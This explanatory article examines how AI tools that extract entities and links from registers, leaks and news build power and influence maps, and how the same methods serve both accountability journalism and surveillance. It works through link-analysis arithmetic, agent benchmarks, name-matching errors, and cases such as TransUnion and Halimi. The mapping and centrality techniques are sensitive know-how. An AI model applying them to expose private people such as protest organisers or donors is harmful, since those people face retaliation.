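# Dual-Use Risks of AI Tools That Map Power and Influence Networks

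## What is a power and influence map, and why can it serve opposite ends?

A power and influence map is a diagram or database of who owns, funds, employs, advises or knows whom. It is a type of network map, which records people, organisations and other things (nodes) and the relationships between them (links). Journalists make such maps to find out who is behind a company, and police make them to work out who belongs to a gang. For a long time, labour limited both uses because somebody had to read each document and enter each link by hand.

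AI systems now do much of that reading. They go through company registers, lobbying filings, grant records, leaks, news archives and social media posts, pick out names, and record how the text relates them. For *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline*, Solovev and Lasser (2026) ran a language model over samples of 300,000 Austrian and 500,000 Polish news articles and got maps with about 970,000 and 1.37 million links, some of them wrong. They want to study whether political elites capture public money. A government, company or political group could use the same methods to find critics it wants to punish.

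### Two maps with one shape

In an invented example, a minister signs a school meals contract with a shell company. Shell companies have little or no business of their own and are set up to hold money or keep a name off the paperwork. A month earlier, the minister met a lobbyist, whose job is to influence officials on behalf of clients. The lobbyist owns the shell company, though the company register lists another name.

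Each of these four facts comes from a different record. The lobbying register lists the meeting, the procurement notice names the winning company, and the ministry has published the signed contract. The ownership comes from a file leaked from the law firm that set the company up. Nobody reading just one of these records would notice anything unusual. Together they form a closed loop, which gives a reporter good reason to start asking questions.

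The same ring could connect people involved in a protest. An organiser signs the permit application for a protest that was announced on a mailing list. The list's account is in someone else's name, but a donor who had met the organiser controls it.

| Link | Contract map | Protest map |
|---|---|---|
| met | The lobbyist met the minister (lobbying register) | The donor met the organiser (tagged photo on social media) |
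| controls | The lobbyist owns the shell company (leaked law-firm file) | The donor controls the mailing list (leaked billing record) |
| is tied to | The shell company won the contract (procurement notice) | The mailing list announced the protest (scraped post) |
| signed | The minister signed the contract (ministry website) | The organiser signed the permit application (city permit file) |

Every node in both maps has exactly two links. An analyst can run the same search on each map, looking for a person who met the signatory and also controls the body on the other side of the event. The search correctly returns the lobbyist in the first map and the donor in the second. The first result reveals a possible conflict of interest involving public money, while the second identifies a private person who supports a cause and would rather not have that known.

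A careful designer could build a tool that uses a language model to read labels such as "minister" and refuses to map anyone without a public office. But the search above doesn't use the label, and whoever builds the map chooses the labels and can just as easily label the organiser an "extremist". A map of officeholders also soon includes people who hold no office. Solovev and Lasser's 102 link types include "spouse" and "child" as well as "position held" and "owned by". Neither map records who is running the search or what they mean to do with the answer.

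The sociologist Kieran Healy worked through something like the protest map with real names. In *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, Healy (2013) played a junior analyst in an imaginary royal spy agency in colonial Boston. His data listed some 260 colonists and the organisations they belonged to, as Stanley (2013) summarised in *Simple Dataset About American Colonists Shows Power of Metadata*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. The technique came from an old paper by another sociologist, Ronald Breiger. It uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each organisation, with a 1 where the person is a member and a 0 where not. The strength of the link between two people is the number of columns in which both have a 1. (In matrix terms, the table is multiplied by its own transpose.) The same table also gives the strength of the link between two organisations, which is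 the number of members they share.

The table included no letters or speeches, yet Healy's analyst soon identified Sam Adams and Paul Revere as "persons of interest", as Duke Today (2013) reported. A British governor would have called that catching the ringleaders and most Americans since would call it spying on patriots, but the multiplication is the same. The exercise is only an illustration. Healy knew beforehand who mattered in Boston, and he wrote in *Following up on Paul Revere* (2013) that it was neither serious history nor serious network analysis. He wanted to give newcomers a feel for how the method works and why it is powerful.

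### The terms, and the records behind the links

Investigators call this kind of work link analysis. It means studying recorded links to find hidden connections, central figures or suspects. Police have practised it since the 1970s, and the *Criminal Intelligence Training Manual for Analysts* from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has a chapter on it under basic techniques. Reporters do similar work, often without calling it that. Friedrich Lindenberg, a technologist at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a non-profit newsroom network, described a typical case in GIJN's *Here's Why Investigative Reporters Need to Know Knowledge Graphs*. A reporter at a conference has a document that ties the prime minister to a company controlled by organised crime and needs to know whether the company is getting government contracts, and someone later sketches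 the network on a napkin.

The knowledge graph in Lindenberg's title is the database version of the napkin. It stores things and the typed relationships between them, so a user can search along a chain of relationships instead of searching for words. OCCRP's version uses a set of definitions called FollowTheMoney, which much of the anti-corruption field now shares. In an example from its documentation, a person, John Doe, and a company, ACME, Inc., are linked by a separate record of a directorship that ran from 24 January 1996 to 1 April 2001. Anyone who drops the dates will take Doe for a current director. A well-kept map also stores the provenance of each link, meaning which document it came from and how it was derived.

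A company's registered shareholder may be another company, which belongs to a third in another country. The beneficial owner is the person at the end of that chain who ultimately owns or controls the first company. Someone who holds 60 per cent of a firm that holds half of a shell company has an indirect stake of 30 per cent in the shell company, and may have more control than that figure suggests. *Modelling beneficial ownership data*, by Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership transparency, lists what a proper record should contain: who has the interest, its type (such as shares or a board seat), the percentage, when it began and ended, and whether the person holds it directly or through others.

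The records that feed these maps come in a few kinds:

- Registers, which are official lists of companies, land, ships or public contracts. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, loads corporate registries into its platform along with shipping records and sanctions lists.
- Filings that the law obliges someone to submit. Lobbying disclosure belongs here: many countries require people who are paid to influence officials to report their clients and the issues or offices they approached, though the detail varies a great deal. Charities' grant returns and reports of campaign donations are other examples.
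- Leaks, such as the files of offshore law firms. ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, lists FollowTheMoney among the data models of its Offshore Leaks Database, so leaked companies can sit in the same graph as registered ones.
- Purchased data. Some of it is ordinary business information. Solovev and Lasser's system can take in records from Orbis and BoardEx, two commercial databases on companies and their directors. Some of it comes from data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it or access to it.
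- Scraped posts, which software copies in bulk from websites and social media: public profiles, event pages, photographs, lists of followers.

Police also use records that they can legally demand. A primer from IALEIA, the professional association of law enforcement intelligence analysts, describes building link charts from telephone and bank records, which a reporter would normally see only through a leak.

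### Dual use

Export-control law uses the term "dual use" for goods with both civilian and military applications. The term needs a slightly different meaning for network maps. A mapping tool is dual-use when people with opposite aims use the same method, the same data and often the same product, but on different targets and with different consequences.

In July 2026, C4ADS published a free toolkit that lets analysts build FollowTheMoney networks in a graph database with a few lines of code. Its worked example is an imaginary money-laundering case around a Mr and Ms Smith, with people, organisations and assets as the nodes and memberships, ownerships and payments as the links. These categories are so general that a membership can tie someone to a crime syndicate, a trade union or a mosque. The toolkit files every person under "legal entity" and every legal entity under "thing", and its sample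 search asks for a legal entity rather than a person to keep the search broad. The format has to be general because nobody knows who the corrupt people are at the start of an investigation, so a format that could describe only them would be useless for finding them.

The overlap is less complete for data, because the law sometimes restricts who may use it even when the technology doesn't. Reporters and security services can both consult a news archive or a company register. But a named person's political affiliation is "special-category" data under European data protection law, which restricts who may process it and why. Solovev and Lasser rely on the exemption for scientific research. Another user would need some other legal basis to process the same file lawfully.

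Reporters and the kinds of agencies they investigate also commonly use the same products. After the journalist Daniel Pearl was kidnapped and murdered in 2002, a team of reporters set out to identify everyone involved. Palantir gave them free use of analysis software it had spent years building for intelligence and defence agencies, its usual customers. According to the Center for Public Integrity, one result was a "human map" of 27 men with some role in the case.

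The same tool has different consequences depending on who uses it and whom it maps. If a reporter publishes the contract map, the minister faces questions in parliament and perhaps an inquiry, with staff to help respond. If a police unit or an employer compiles the protest map, it may never publish anything. The organiser loses a job or gets a visit at home, the donor stops giving, and a few hundred people quietly leave the mailing list. Knowing who holds the tool is not enough to tell the uses apart, since police also investigate corrupt ministers and reporters also name private people.

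Developers have responded to this risk in different ways. C4ADS posted its toolkit on a code-sharing site where anyone can download it. Solovev and Lasser intend their system for accountability research, but they note that news also mentions private citizens and that the same ability to reconstruct personal ties can support surveillance. For now, they review each request for access.

### Lombardi's drawings

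People were making maps like these for the public before computers could extract the information from news articles. From 1994 until his death in March 2000, the American artist Mark Lombardi drew financial scandals in pencil, some on sheets twelve feet wide. He kept his facts on roughly 14,500 index cards. *The Recent Drawings* (Lombardi, 2001), published posthumously, describes how he gathered news items and other published accounts about one bank or group of people, condensed them into short statements of fact, and arranged these on the page. Arrows and broken lines stood for hierarchy, the movement of money and other relationships. Some drawings have a second layer in red for lawsuits, indictments and other legal action. He insisted that everything came from the public record.

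His last big drawing, *BCCI, ICIC & FAB*, is about eleven feet wide and shows the network around the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a money-laundering bank that regulators eventually shut. According to the Whitney Museum, which owns the drawing, the circles are the main participants and the lines are their often dubious connections. The participants include governments as well as criminals.

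A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an FBI agent telephoned the Whitney and asked to see a drawing by Mark Lombardi. NPR's *The 'Conspiracy' Art of Mark Lombardi* (2003) reported the call, as did Lawrence Rinder, a curator at the museum, in the Village Voice's *Of Friendsters and Foes*. Mendelsohn, in *Mark Lombardi (1951-2000)*, adds that the agent hoped to learn about Osama bin Laden's network. Rinder wrote in the Village Voice, around the time of a 2003 exhibition, that the museum had told the agent to come during opening hours and that nobody knew whether the FBI ever did. Much later he recalled an assistant telling him that he had just missed them, a version that Dean repeats in *Death Defying Acts of Art and Conspiracy*. The call is well documented, but the visit is doubtful, because Rinder's earlier account is closer to the event and deserves more trust.

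Rinder thought people were making too much of the story. He pointed out that a Lombardi arrow signifies only "influence", so arrows leading from George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein don't mean the two were working together. He also thought America's spies had little use for such a drawing when the Pentagon had been building Total Information Awareness, a vast database programme that covered "the same territory" of individuals, organisations, deals and transfers. Congress cut off the programme's funding in 2003. Rinder is probably right about the drawing's value as evidence. But although the FBI could have read every book and article that Lombardi read, the drawing presumably appealed to it because Lombardi had already put them together. He had done so to show the public what banks and governments had been up to.

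Lombardi needed years to map a handful of scandals, and the agent had to call a museum. Neither limit applies any longer. Most of the evidence about the consequences comes from three settings: investigative journalism, where reporters and watchdog groups trace hidden ownership and corruption; link analysis by police and immigration agencies; and the data-broker trade, which sells the raw material to almost anyone who can pay. In each setting, the question is when mapping helps hold powerful people to account and when it exposes others to their power.

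## How does AI turn scattered records into a network map?

A program that builds a network map does roughly what Lombardi did with his index cards. It collects documents, picks out the names and the relationships between them, works out which names belong to the same person, and makes the result searchable. Many systems now add an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step. The agent takes a question in ordinary language and follows links across the map until it has an answer.

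In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026), computational social scientists at ETH Zurich, built the whole sequence for company notices in the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce and measured how well most of the steps worked. They ran their tests on a computer with an Apple M2 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a decent laptop has. They paid for access to a language model and put their code online.

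### Collecting the records

The gazette is the Swiss federal platform for legally binding company notices, including those on foundings, management changes, bankruptcies and liquidations. Anyone can read it, but finding out which failed companies had shared a founder would mean going through the notices one at a time, in German, French or Italian. Capozzi and Helbing downloaded 7,014,137 records covering September 2018 to September 2025.

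Several records often concern the same event, so the seven million records cover 2,180,645 events. Each record has fixed fields, such as the type of notice, the date and, for a company, its official number, address and capital, which ordinary software can load without AI. The rest is free text, and most of the people appear only there. A notice suspending a bankruptcy can be as short as 163 characters, while one from a complicated bankruptcy can be more than a hundred times as long and name several creditors and liquidators.

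Only 13 per cent of company registers return structured data on shareholders, according to Kyckr's *3 Reasons Why UBO Identification Is Getting Harder in 2026* ("UBO" stands for ultimate beneficial owner). Kyckr is a vendor and has a reason to make the job sound hard, but anyone mapping networks across several countries will still have to extract some links from text, the step where language models have made the most difference.

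### Extracting names and relationships

For the free text, Capozzi and Helbing used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Much stronger models now exist. They prompted it to find every person and company in a notice, label each one's role ("creditor", "liquidator") and return the answer in a fixed format that a program could load. The prompt also had rules for known problems. For example, if a notice mentioned only "the bankruptcy office", the model had to add the city. Without that rule, a single node called "bankruptcy office" would join unrelated bankrupt companies all over Switzerland.

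Cost limited the model's input to 541,345 foundings, bankruptcies and liquidations, about a quarter of all events, and to the first 2,000 characters of each text. Notices of later management changes stay on the map with their text attached, but people named only in that text are not linked to the notice.

Even so, the language model supplied 606,392 of the map's 663,900 person nodes, or 91 per cent. (One person can have several nodes.) By contrast, 89 per cent of company nodes came from the fixed fields.

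Capozzi and Helbing then checked the model's output by hand on 120 notices. They measured precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of items in the text that the model found.

| What the model extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 96% |
| Companies | 93% | 65% |
| Roles | 72% | 61% |
| Which person or company had which role | 70% | 48% |

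The model was very good at finding people but much worse at identifying their roles. Three in ten of its name-role pairings were wrong, and it missed more than half of the true ones, even under lenient marking that counted the German "Inhaber" and the English "Owner" as the same role. The sample is small, and a 2026 model would probably do better. But these errors matter in a network map because a person's role determines what the link means. Mislabeling a bankrupt company's director as a creditor, for example, would show someone who may have caused the loss as someone who suffered it.

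Having a second model criticise the first helps with part of this. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, most of them from the asset manager Vanguard, surveyed this kind of work in *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026). In one system they describe, FinReflectKG, a critic checks each extracted relationship against a list of permitted types, and a correction model revises or drops any that fail. In tests, the system found more of the important facts than a single pass did, but the relationships were no more faithful to the source text. A relationship can be of a permitted type and still be wrong. In another dataset in the survey, models mistook the purchase of part of a company's shares for a takeover.

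### Deciding who is who

The next step, entity resolution, is deciding whether two records refer to the same person or organisation. For companies, the official number is usually enough. The gazette has no such number for people, so Capozzi and Helbing had to match them by name.

Their method is simple enough to do by hand. The program puts a name into lower case, removes punctuation, sorts the words alphabetically and joins them. "John Doe" and "Doe, John" both become "doejohn", so the program ties both records to one node, which they call a name hub. "John A. Doe" becomes "adoejohn" and stays separate, because the program only links exact matches. They chose to miss some true matches because they thought false ones would do more harm.

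They also tested a sample of 1,000 hubs and found that 96 per cent of the 1,191 names in it resembled the name of their hub. This shows that the hubs group similar spellings, but not that the records in a hub belong to one person. They don't report recall for people, since that would require finding every missed match in seven million publications.

The name "Donald John Trump", an example from the GIJN article by Lindenberg, fits both the president born in 1946 and his eldest son, born in 1977. The Swiss rule would link both men to the hub "donaldjohntrump". OCCRP's search platform, Aleph, also compares birth dates, nationalities, addresses and identifiers, and ranks the candidate matches for a reporter to judge. Neither method can reliably distinguish two people who share a name and have no other details on record.

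### An event between every person and company

The finished Swiss map is a knowledge graph with 5,246,309 nodes and 4,729,070 links. It has nodes for people, companies, name hubs and each published event, and people connect to companies only through these event nodes. For example, someone who founded a bakery in 2019 has a link to the founding notice, which also links to the bakery. If she acts as liquidator of a garage in 2024, a second notice connects her to the garage. The path from bakery to garage therefore runs through two dated publications, and a user can open each of them.

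This design keeps the date and source document for each connection. A direct link labelled "associated with" would be quicker to search but would lose both. The model can still mistake a creditor for a director, but a reader who opens the linked notice can see the error.

### Finding the person in the middle

Once the links are in place, simple arithmetic can pick out people nobody had thought to ask about. Healy took the method for his Boston exercise from Breiger's *The Duality of Persons and Groups* (1974). For example, suppose Ann belongs to groups 1 and 2, Ben to groups 2 and 3, and Cara only to group 3. Counting the groups each pair shares shows that Ben is linked to both Ann and Cara, who have no group in common.

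| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call this table A. Its transpose, written Aᵀ, is the same table turned on its side, with groups as rows and people as columns. Multiplying A by Aᵀ means comparing every two people column by column and adding up the products. For Ann and Ben that gives (1×0) + (1×1) + (0×1) = 1, so they share one group. For Ben and Cara it is (0×0) + (1×0) + (1×1) = 1. For Ann and Cara it is (1×0) + (1×0) + (0×1) = 0. The full result is another table:

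| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal gives the number of groups each person belongs to. The entry for Ann and Cara is zero because they have no group in common. The only path between them goes through Ben, so removing Ben would split the network in two. Multiplying in the other order, Aᵀ by A, compares groups instead of people and shows that group 2 connects groups 1 and 3.

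If the groups are company boards, one firm's plans might reach another through Ben, and if they are protest groups, arresting him would cut Ann's friends off from Cara's. Breiger's examples of suitable groups included corporate boards and political factions. He wrote that the membership lists could come from published sources, from interviews "or by any other means".

Healy took his table of 254 colonists and seven organisations from the appendix to a history by David Hackett Fischer. After the multiplication, he calculated each person's betweenness, roughly the number of shortest paths between other people that run through that person. Ben scores 1, for the path between Ann and Cara, who each score 0. Revere scored highest with 3,839, followed by Thomas Urann with 2,185 and Joseph Warren with 1,817.

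Revere's lead depends partly on which measure is used. On one that gives more weight to links with people who are themselves central, three lesser-known men scored 1.00 and Revere 0.99. The table also had faults. One of its seven "organisations" was a London list of enemies, which people were probably put on without joining. A historian told Healy that newer research had questioned the table's accuracy, and Healy later noted that with errors in the data fixed, this list and a political club called the North Caucus shared 16 members, not the 20 in his post. None of this spoils the demonstration, but a real spy agency might have arrested people based on the first version.

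In a larger set of records, the problem is often too many links. Breiger reanalysed a 1941 study of eighteen women and the fourteen social events they attended. Of the 153 possible pairs, 139 had attended at least one event in common, so a map would connect nearly everyone. He removed the four events that shared guests with every other event. The share of pairs that were connected fell from 91 to 30 per cent, and two cliques appeared that closely matched those earlier researchers had found by laboriously reshuffling rows and columns. Each of Breiger's cliques included one extra woman, whom the earlier researchers had considered marginal. Somebody has to choose what to leave out of any big map, and that choice affects who ends up in a clique.

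The multiplication also loses information. As Faust (1997) pointed out in the journal *Social Networks*, the membership table determines the person-to-person table, but not the reverse. The second table above shows that Ben and Cara share one group, but not whether it was a choir or a conspiracy. An analyst who receives only that table can't see the reason for any link. The Swiss map avoids this problem by keeping an event in the middle.

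Capozzi and Helbing offer an optional privacy layer, but the Revere result suggests it would hide little from whoever runs the map. The layer replaces names, places and event descriptions with fixed-length codes, using the standard cryptographic function HMAC-SHA256, and leaves the links unchanged. Revere's name would become a string of random-looking characters, but his betweenness would still be 3,839. Authorised users can keep a table that translates the codes back. The layer could keep names from the language model and from staff without the table, but it would not protect Revere from the organisation that holds the table. Capozzi and Helbing did not turn the layer on in their tests, so its effect on the quality of the answers is unknown.

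### Working out who controls a company

Ownership needs a different calculation. Imagine that a woman owns 51 per cent of Alpha, which owns 51 per cent of Beta, which owns 51 per cent of Gamma. To find her stake at each level, multiply along the chain:

- Alpha: 51%
- Beta: 0.51 × 0.51 = 26%
- Gamma: 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 13.3%

If Gamma pays out a million francs in dividends and each company passes its share up, she gets about 133,000 francs. But with one vote per share, she still controls Gamma. Her majority in Alpha lets her choose its board, which uses Alpha's majority in Beta to choose Beta's board, which in turn chooses Gamma's.

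Rules on disclosing owners commonly set a threshold of about 25 per cent. A program that only multiplied percentages and compared the result with that threshold would report her as an owner of Beta but not of Gamma. It would report an investor who held the other 49 per cent of Gamma, although she can always outvote that investor. EU definitions cover control as well as ownership, as Moody's notes, so under those definitions the mistake would come from the tool's design rather than the law.

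The remedy is to calculate control separately. A person controls a company if the votes she holds herself, plus those held by companies she already controls, come to more than half. The program repeats this test until it finds no more companies she controls. For example, if she controls two firms that hold 30 and 25 per cent of the votes in a third, she controls the third as well, with 55 per cent. When a shareholding changes, the program has to check whether each conclusion still holds. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that recalculates only the conclusions the change affects.

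Whichever calculation the program uses, a calculated owner is not the same as a declared one. Kyckr gives the example of a 60 per cent holding in a company that owns 80 per cent of another. The effective stake is 48 per cent, but nobody filed that figure, and on screen it looks the same as a declared one. Declared owners can mislead too, because a chain of ownership that ends in a named person may end in the wrong one. Britain's company register listed one named woman as the person with significant control of two cryptocurrency exchanges that had handled roughly a billion dollars in transfers to people and entities affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Indicator's *Finding the real owner of a company* uses the exchanges to warn that the register often doesn't list the ultimate owner.

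### Letting an agent follow the links

Searching a graph used to require someone who could write database queries. In the Swiss system, Capozzi and Helbing give that job to an agent running on the same small model. First, a router sorts the question into one of five types and gives the agent only the tools that suit it. For example, "Show the top ten crypto companies in Zurich by capital" needs a tool that filters and ranks. Without one, the agent might page through hundreds of company records to work out the ranking itself. The agent then calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next, up to four times. When a search fails, the program reports what went wrong and suggests another approach, such as looking for a missing company number or searching the raw text. The model writes the answer in a separate call. A dashboard displays the records the agent retrieved and the tools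 it called, so that users can check the answer.

To test whether this extra work improved the answers, the researchers wrote 60 questions, checked the correct answers against the original notices, and had GPT-5 score each reply from 0 to 1 for correctness. They compared the agent with ordinary text search, in which a program finds passages that seem relevant and a language model answers from them, and with versions of the agent that each had one part removed.

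| System | Mean correctness |
|---|---|
| Text search by meaning | 0.14 |
| Text search by keyword | 0.24 |
| Text search by both | 0.26 |
| Agent without the people and companies found by the model | 0.55 |
| Agent limited to one attempt | 0.55 |
| Agent without the router | 0.71 |
| Full agent | 0.83 |

Even the weakest version of the agent scored twice as high as the best text search. This makes sense, because the answer to a question about a person's connections may not be in any single passage. Removing the names the model had extracted lowered the score about as much as removing the agent's further attempts. The router helped most in a second test of 300 questions, where the agent failed outright 28 per cent of the time without it and 7 per cent with it. GPT-5 wrote those questions from the graph, so they test whether the agent can find what the map contains, not whether the map is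 accurate.

The mean of 0.83 is an average score, not the share of answers that were right. When people rechecked 40 of GPT-5's marks, they broadly agreed with it (a correlation of 0.72), but some marks were odd. GPT-5 gave 0.40 for relevance to a reply that listed a person's possible connections and warned that the database could not confirm the records belonged to the same person. That warning is arguably the best part of the reply, because the tool connects named people to bankruptcies.

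The agent also made mistakes of its own. In one conversation, it mistook a company in liquidation for a different company from the one the user had asked about, and its next answer overstated the number of connected firms. In another, it gave the address of a new branch as the headquarters and based later answers on that. A user who read only the last answer would have no reason to suspect that an earlier one was wrong. The researchers have not tested whether the dashboard helps experts catch such errors, or whether the system works on another country's register.

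### What agents still miss

By late 2026, agents had become good at recovering from a poor first search. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can find evidence they missed at first and revise a record when new information arrives. They are much less confident that an agent can tell when it has searched enough. When a new fact conflicts with an old link, some systems keep the link but mark it as valid only up to the date of the change, so a user can still look up who sat on a board three years earlier.

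Ownership checks show the difficulty. Taktile's *Realistic benchmarks for financial AI* (2026) includes UBO-Bench, a test with 104 ownership-tracing cases from British and German registers and another 121 in which the agent must tell a human reviewer what to do next. A tracing case counts only if the agent correctly reports the owners, the outcome for each company and any conflicts in the records. In one British case that Zhang and colleagues describe, every chain of companies ended in a named shareholder, which met the agent's rule for stopping. But according to a separate filing, the company had a controlling person whom it had not yet identified. Agents flagged the gap more often when their instructions explicitly told them to keep such cases open, though this relies on somebody foreseeing the problem.

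A stronger model can still stop too soon. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, on 24 real cryptocurrency cases. The model started with a few known transfers and had up to 50 rounds of queries to follow the money from account to account. Like someone tracing shareholders, it had to decide which branch to follow and when to give up. Averaged over the cases, 81 per cent of the transfers it reported belonged to the case, and it found 60 per cent of those it should have found.

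The averages combine very different results for large and small cases. In the three largest cases, precision stayed above 85 per cent while recall fell below 2 per cent. For the theft from the exchange Upbit, the agent reported 1,800 transfers when it should have found 431,719. About 85 per cent of those it reported were right, but it missed nearly the whole network. A reader who checked a sample of the reported links could not tell that so many were missing. In a small case, by contrast, the agent found all 51 relevant transfers but also reported 282 others.

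Some gaps arise because an agent judges its progress by its own notes. Zhang and colleagues describe another blockchain test, ABF-Bench, in which the agent kept a list of leads. In some runs it finished the list and submitted its findings before using all its queries. About a quarter of the links known to the researchers were on branches it had never listed.

Errors can also remain after a record is corrected. In simulations by Paul Deepakraj Retinraj that Zhang and colleagues discuss, agents had to repair a plan after a fact it relied on changed. Checking only the decisions that used the fact directly often left the plan wrong, because later decisions depended on earlier ones without mentioning the fact. A network map has the same weakness. If a register corrects a shareholder's name, the program can fix the link in seconds, but a memo that names the wrong man as the hidden owner may stay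 unchanged, along with any watch list based on it.

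## What does a link on the map prove?

A link on a network map can mislead in three ways. It can be false, usually because two people share a name. It can be true but out of date, like a directorship that ended years ago. Or it can be true and current but mean something different from what the reader assumes. This last error is the hardest to catch, because anyone who checks the source document will find that the link exists.

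### Two people with one name

Suppose an investigator searches a register of a million names for 100 people who really are in it. The matching program finds 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The search returns:

- true matches: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false matches: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The program finds 95 per cent of the targets (its recall), but only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags, or 9 per cent, are right (its precision). Its precision is low because the register has ten thousand names for every target, so even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. Statisticians call the share of real targets among everyone searched the base rate. If the register held 10,000 targets, the same program would return 9,500 true matches and 990 false ones, and 91 per cent of its flags would be right.

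A matching program can therefore score well on a test and still do poorly in a real search. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matching programs on pairs of records from OpenSanctions, which merges sanctions lists and similar sources into one database. In 77 per cent of the pairs, both records concerned the same person or thing, so a program that always answered "same" would have been right that often. The rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using was right 85 per cent of the time. It found nearly all the true matches, but its scores imply that it also accepted about six in ten of the false ones. For example, it gave 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of records for two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different fathers and different national ID numbers. The best language model did far better, scoring 99 per cent on a measure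 that combines precision and recall, but it should not be expected to score that high in a search where one name in ten thousand is a target.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez had agreed terms on a car at a Nissan dealership when the salesman told him he was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit agencies, had put an alert on his credit report because his name resembled two on the Treasury's list of people with whom Americans may not do business. The software had compared only first and last names. According to the Ninth Circuit's 2020 appeal ruling in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*, the same report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and showed that the two listed men were born in 1951 and the 1960s.

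TransUnion had by then lost an earlier case over such alerts and started to require an exact match, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But it could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate. Presumably very few people on the Treasury's list apply for American car loans in their own names, so the base rate of true matches was close to zero. In seven months of 2011, TransUnion sent letters about an alert to 8,185 people, all wrongly flagged. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which the appeal court reduced to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court threw out most of that award, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a possible lender sue over the false alerts.

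Checking a second piece of information about each person greatly increases the share of flags that are right. Suppose a birth-date check removes 98 per cent of the false matches in the first example and 1 per cent of the true ones. About 94 true matches and 20 false ones remain, so 82 per cent of the remaining flags are right.

For very common names, even a birth date is not enough to identify someone. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion from the US consumer finance regulator, cites a court's estimate that more than 125,000 people called David Smith live in the United States. If their birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, about four would share each date. The risk of a false match is higher for Hispanic people, because 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white people.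 The regulator concluded that matching by name alone broke the law on credit reports. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, though the law still requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

Language models can help with the checking, but they sometimes clear people who are on a sanctions list. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) invented 12,200 bank customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the British and EU sanctions lists. A name search alone would have flagged 136 innocent customers for an investigator for every 1,000 screened. A rule that cleared anyone whose birth date plainly conflicted with the list cut this to 24, and three language models that also compared the names cut it to between 1 and 17. But the models also cleared about 2 per cent of the people who were on the list. The date rule cleared none of them, after Huyut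 excluded 21 customers whose birth dates were corrupted by a programming error. He recommends using a model only behind a fixed date check, with every doubt about a name passed to a human investigator.

On a network map, a false match can do more harm than a missed one, because it links one person's family, companies and creditors to a stranger's. Banks that check customers against a watchlist worry most about missing someone who is on it.

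### Links that have expired

ICIJ's Offshore Leaks Database holds more than 810,000 offshore companies and trusts from several leaks, and each leak stops at a different date. ICIJ says the first set runs to 2010, the Panama Papers to 2015 and parts of the Pandora Papers to 2020. Someone who sold a company in 2016 can still appear as its shareholder unless a later leak covers the sale.

Dates on a link help if people read them correctly. One ICIJ record, taken from Aruba's company register, lists a managing director who started in October 2000, with no end date. The register data stops in 2016, so the missing date means at most that he still held the job then. A program that treats an empty end date as "current" would show him as managing director today.

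### A real payment with the wrong meaning

Mohammad Halimi, an Afghan scholar, went to work for the Taliban's foreign ministry in 1998 and became its chief of protocol. American forces held him at Bagram air base in 2002 and 2003. He later served as a deputy justice minister and as minister for religious affairs in the government the Taliban were fighting, and fled when they returned to power in 2021. The US Institute of Peace, which Congress created to work on conflicts abroad, gave him a $132,000 contract. Scott Worden, a former employee of the institute, told The Washington Times (2025) that Halimi trained Afghan women's rights advocates in Islamic principles and studied how the Taliban's treatment of women violated Islamic and international law.

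In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, took over the institute's offices and files. On 31 March it cancelled Halimi's contract and within hours listed the payment on X, calling him "an ex-Taliban member". Afghanistan International's *Former Taliban Member Received $132,000 From US Institute of Peace* (2025) noted that DOGE did not disclose what the money was for. A post the next day, which Musk shared, claimed that DOGE had found fraud and waste "including payments to Taliban", though Halimi had left the group.

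A few days later, according to the ProPublica story *DOGE Targeted Him on Social Media. Then the Taliban Took His Family* (Asher-Schapiro and Bing, 2025), Taliban intelligence agents blindfolded three of Halimi's relatives in Afghanistan and took them to a remote prison. The agents beat them repeatedly and questioned them about Halimi and his work for the United States. The reporters interviewed nobody inside Afghanistan, so their account of the detention relies on people who spoke from elsewhere. Several relatives have since left the country, and ProPublica is keeping their whereabouts secret, which protects them but makes the story harder for others to check. A Taliban spokesperson declined to answer questions about the family.

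The State Department defended ending the contract. Darren Beattie, one of its undersecretaries and by then acting president of the institute, said defending such a use of taxpayers' money was "an insult to our nation", the conservative outlet Blaze Media reported in *State Department isn't buying ProPublica's sob story about Taliban alumnus*. The article also quoted a 2017 Deutsche Welle interview in which Halimi said he had supported the Taliban and was still on friendly terms with them.

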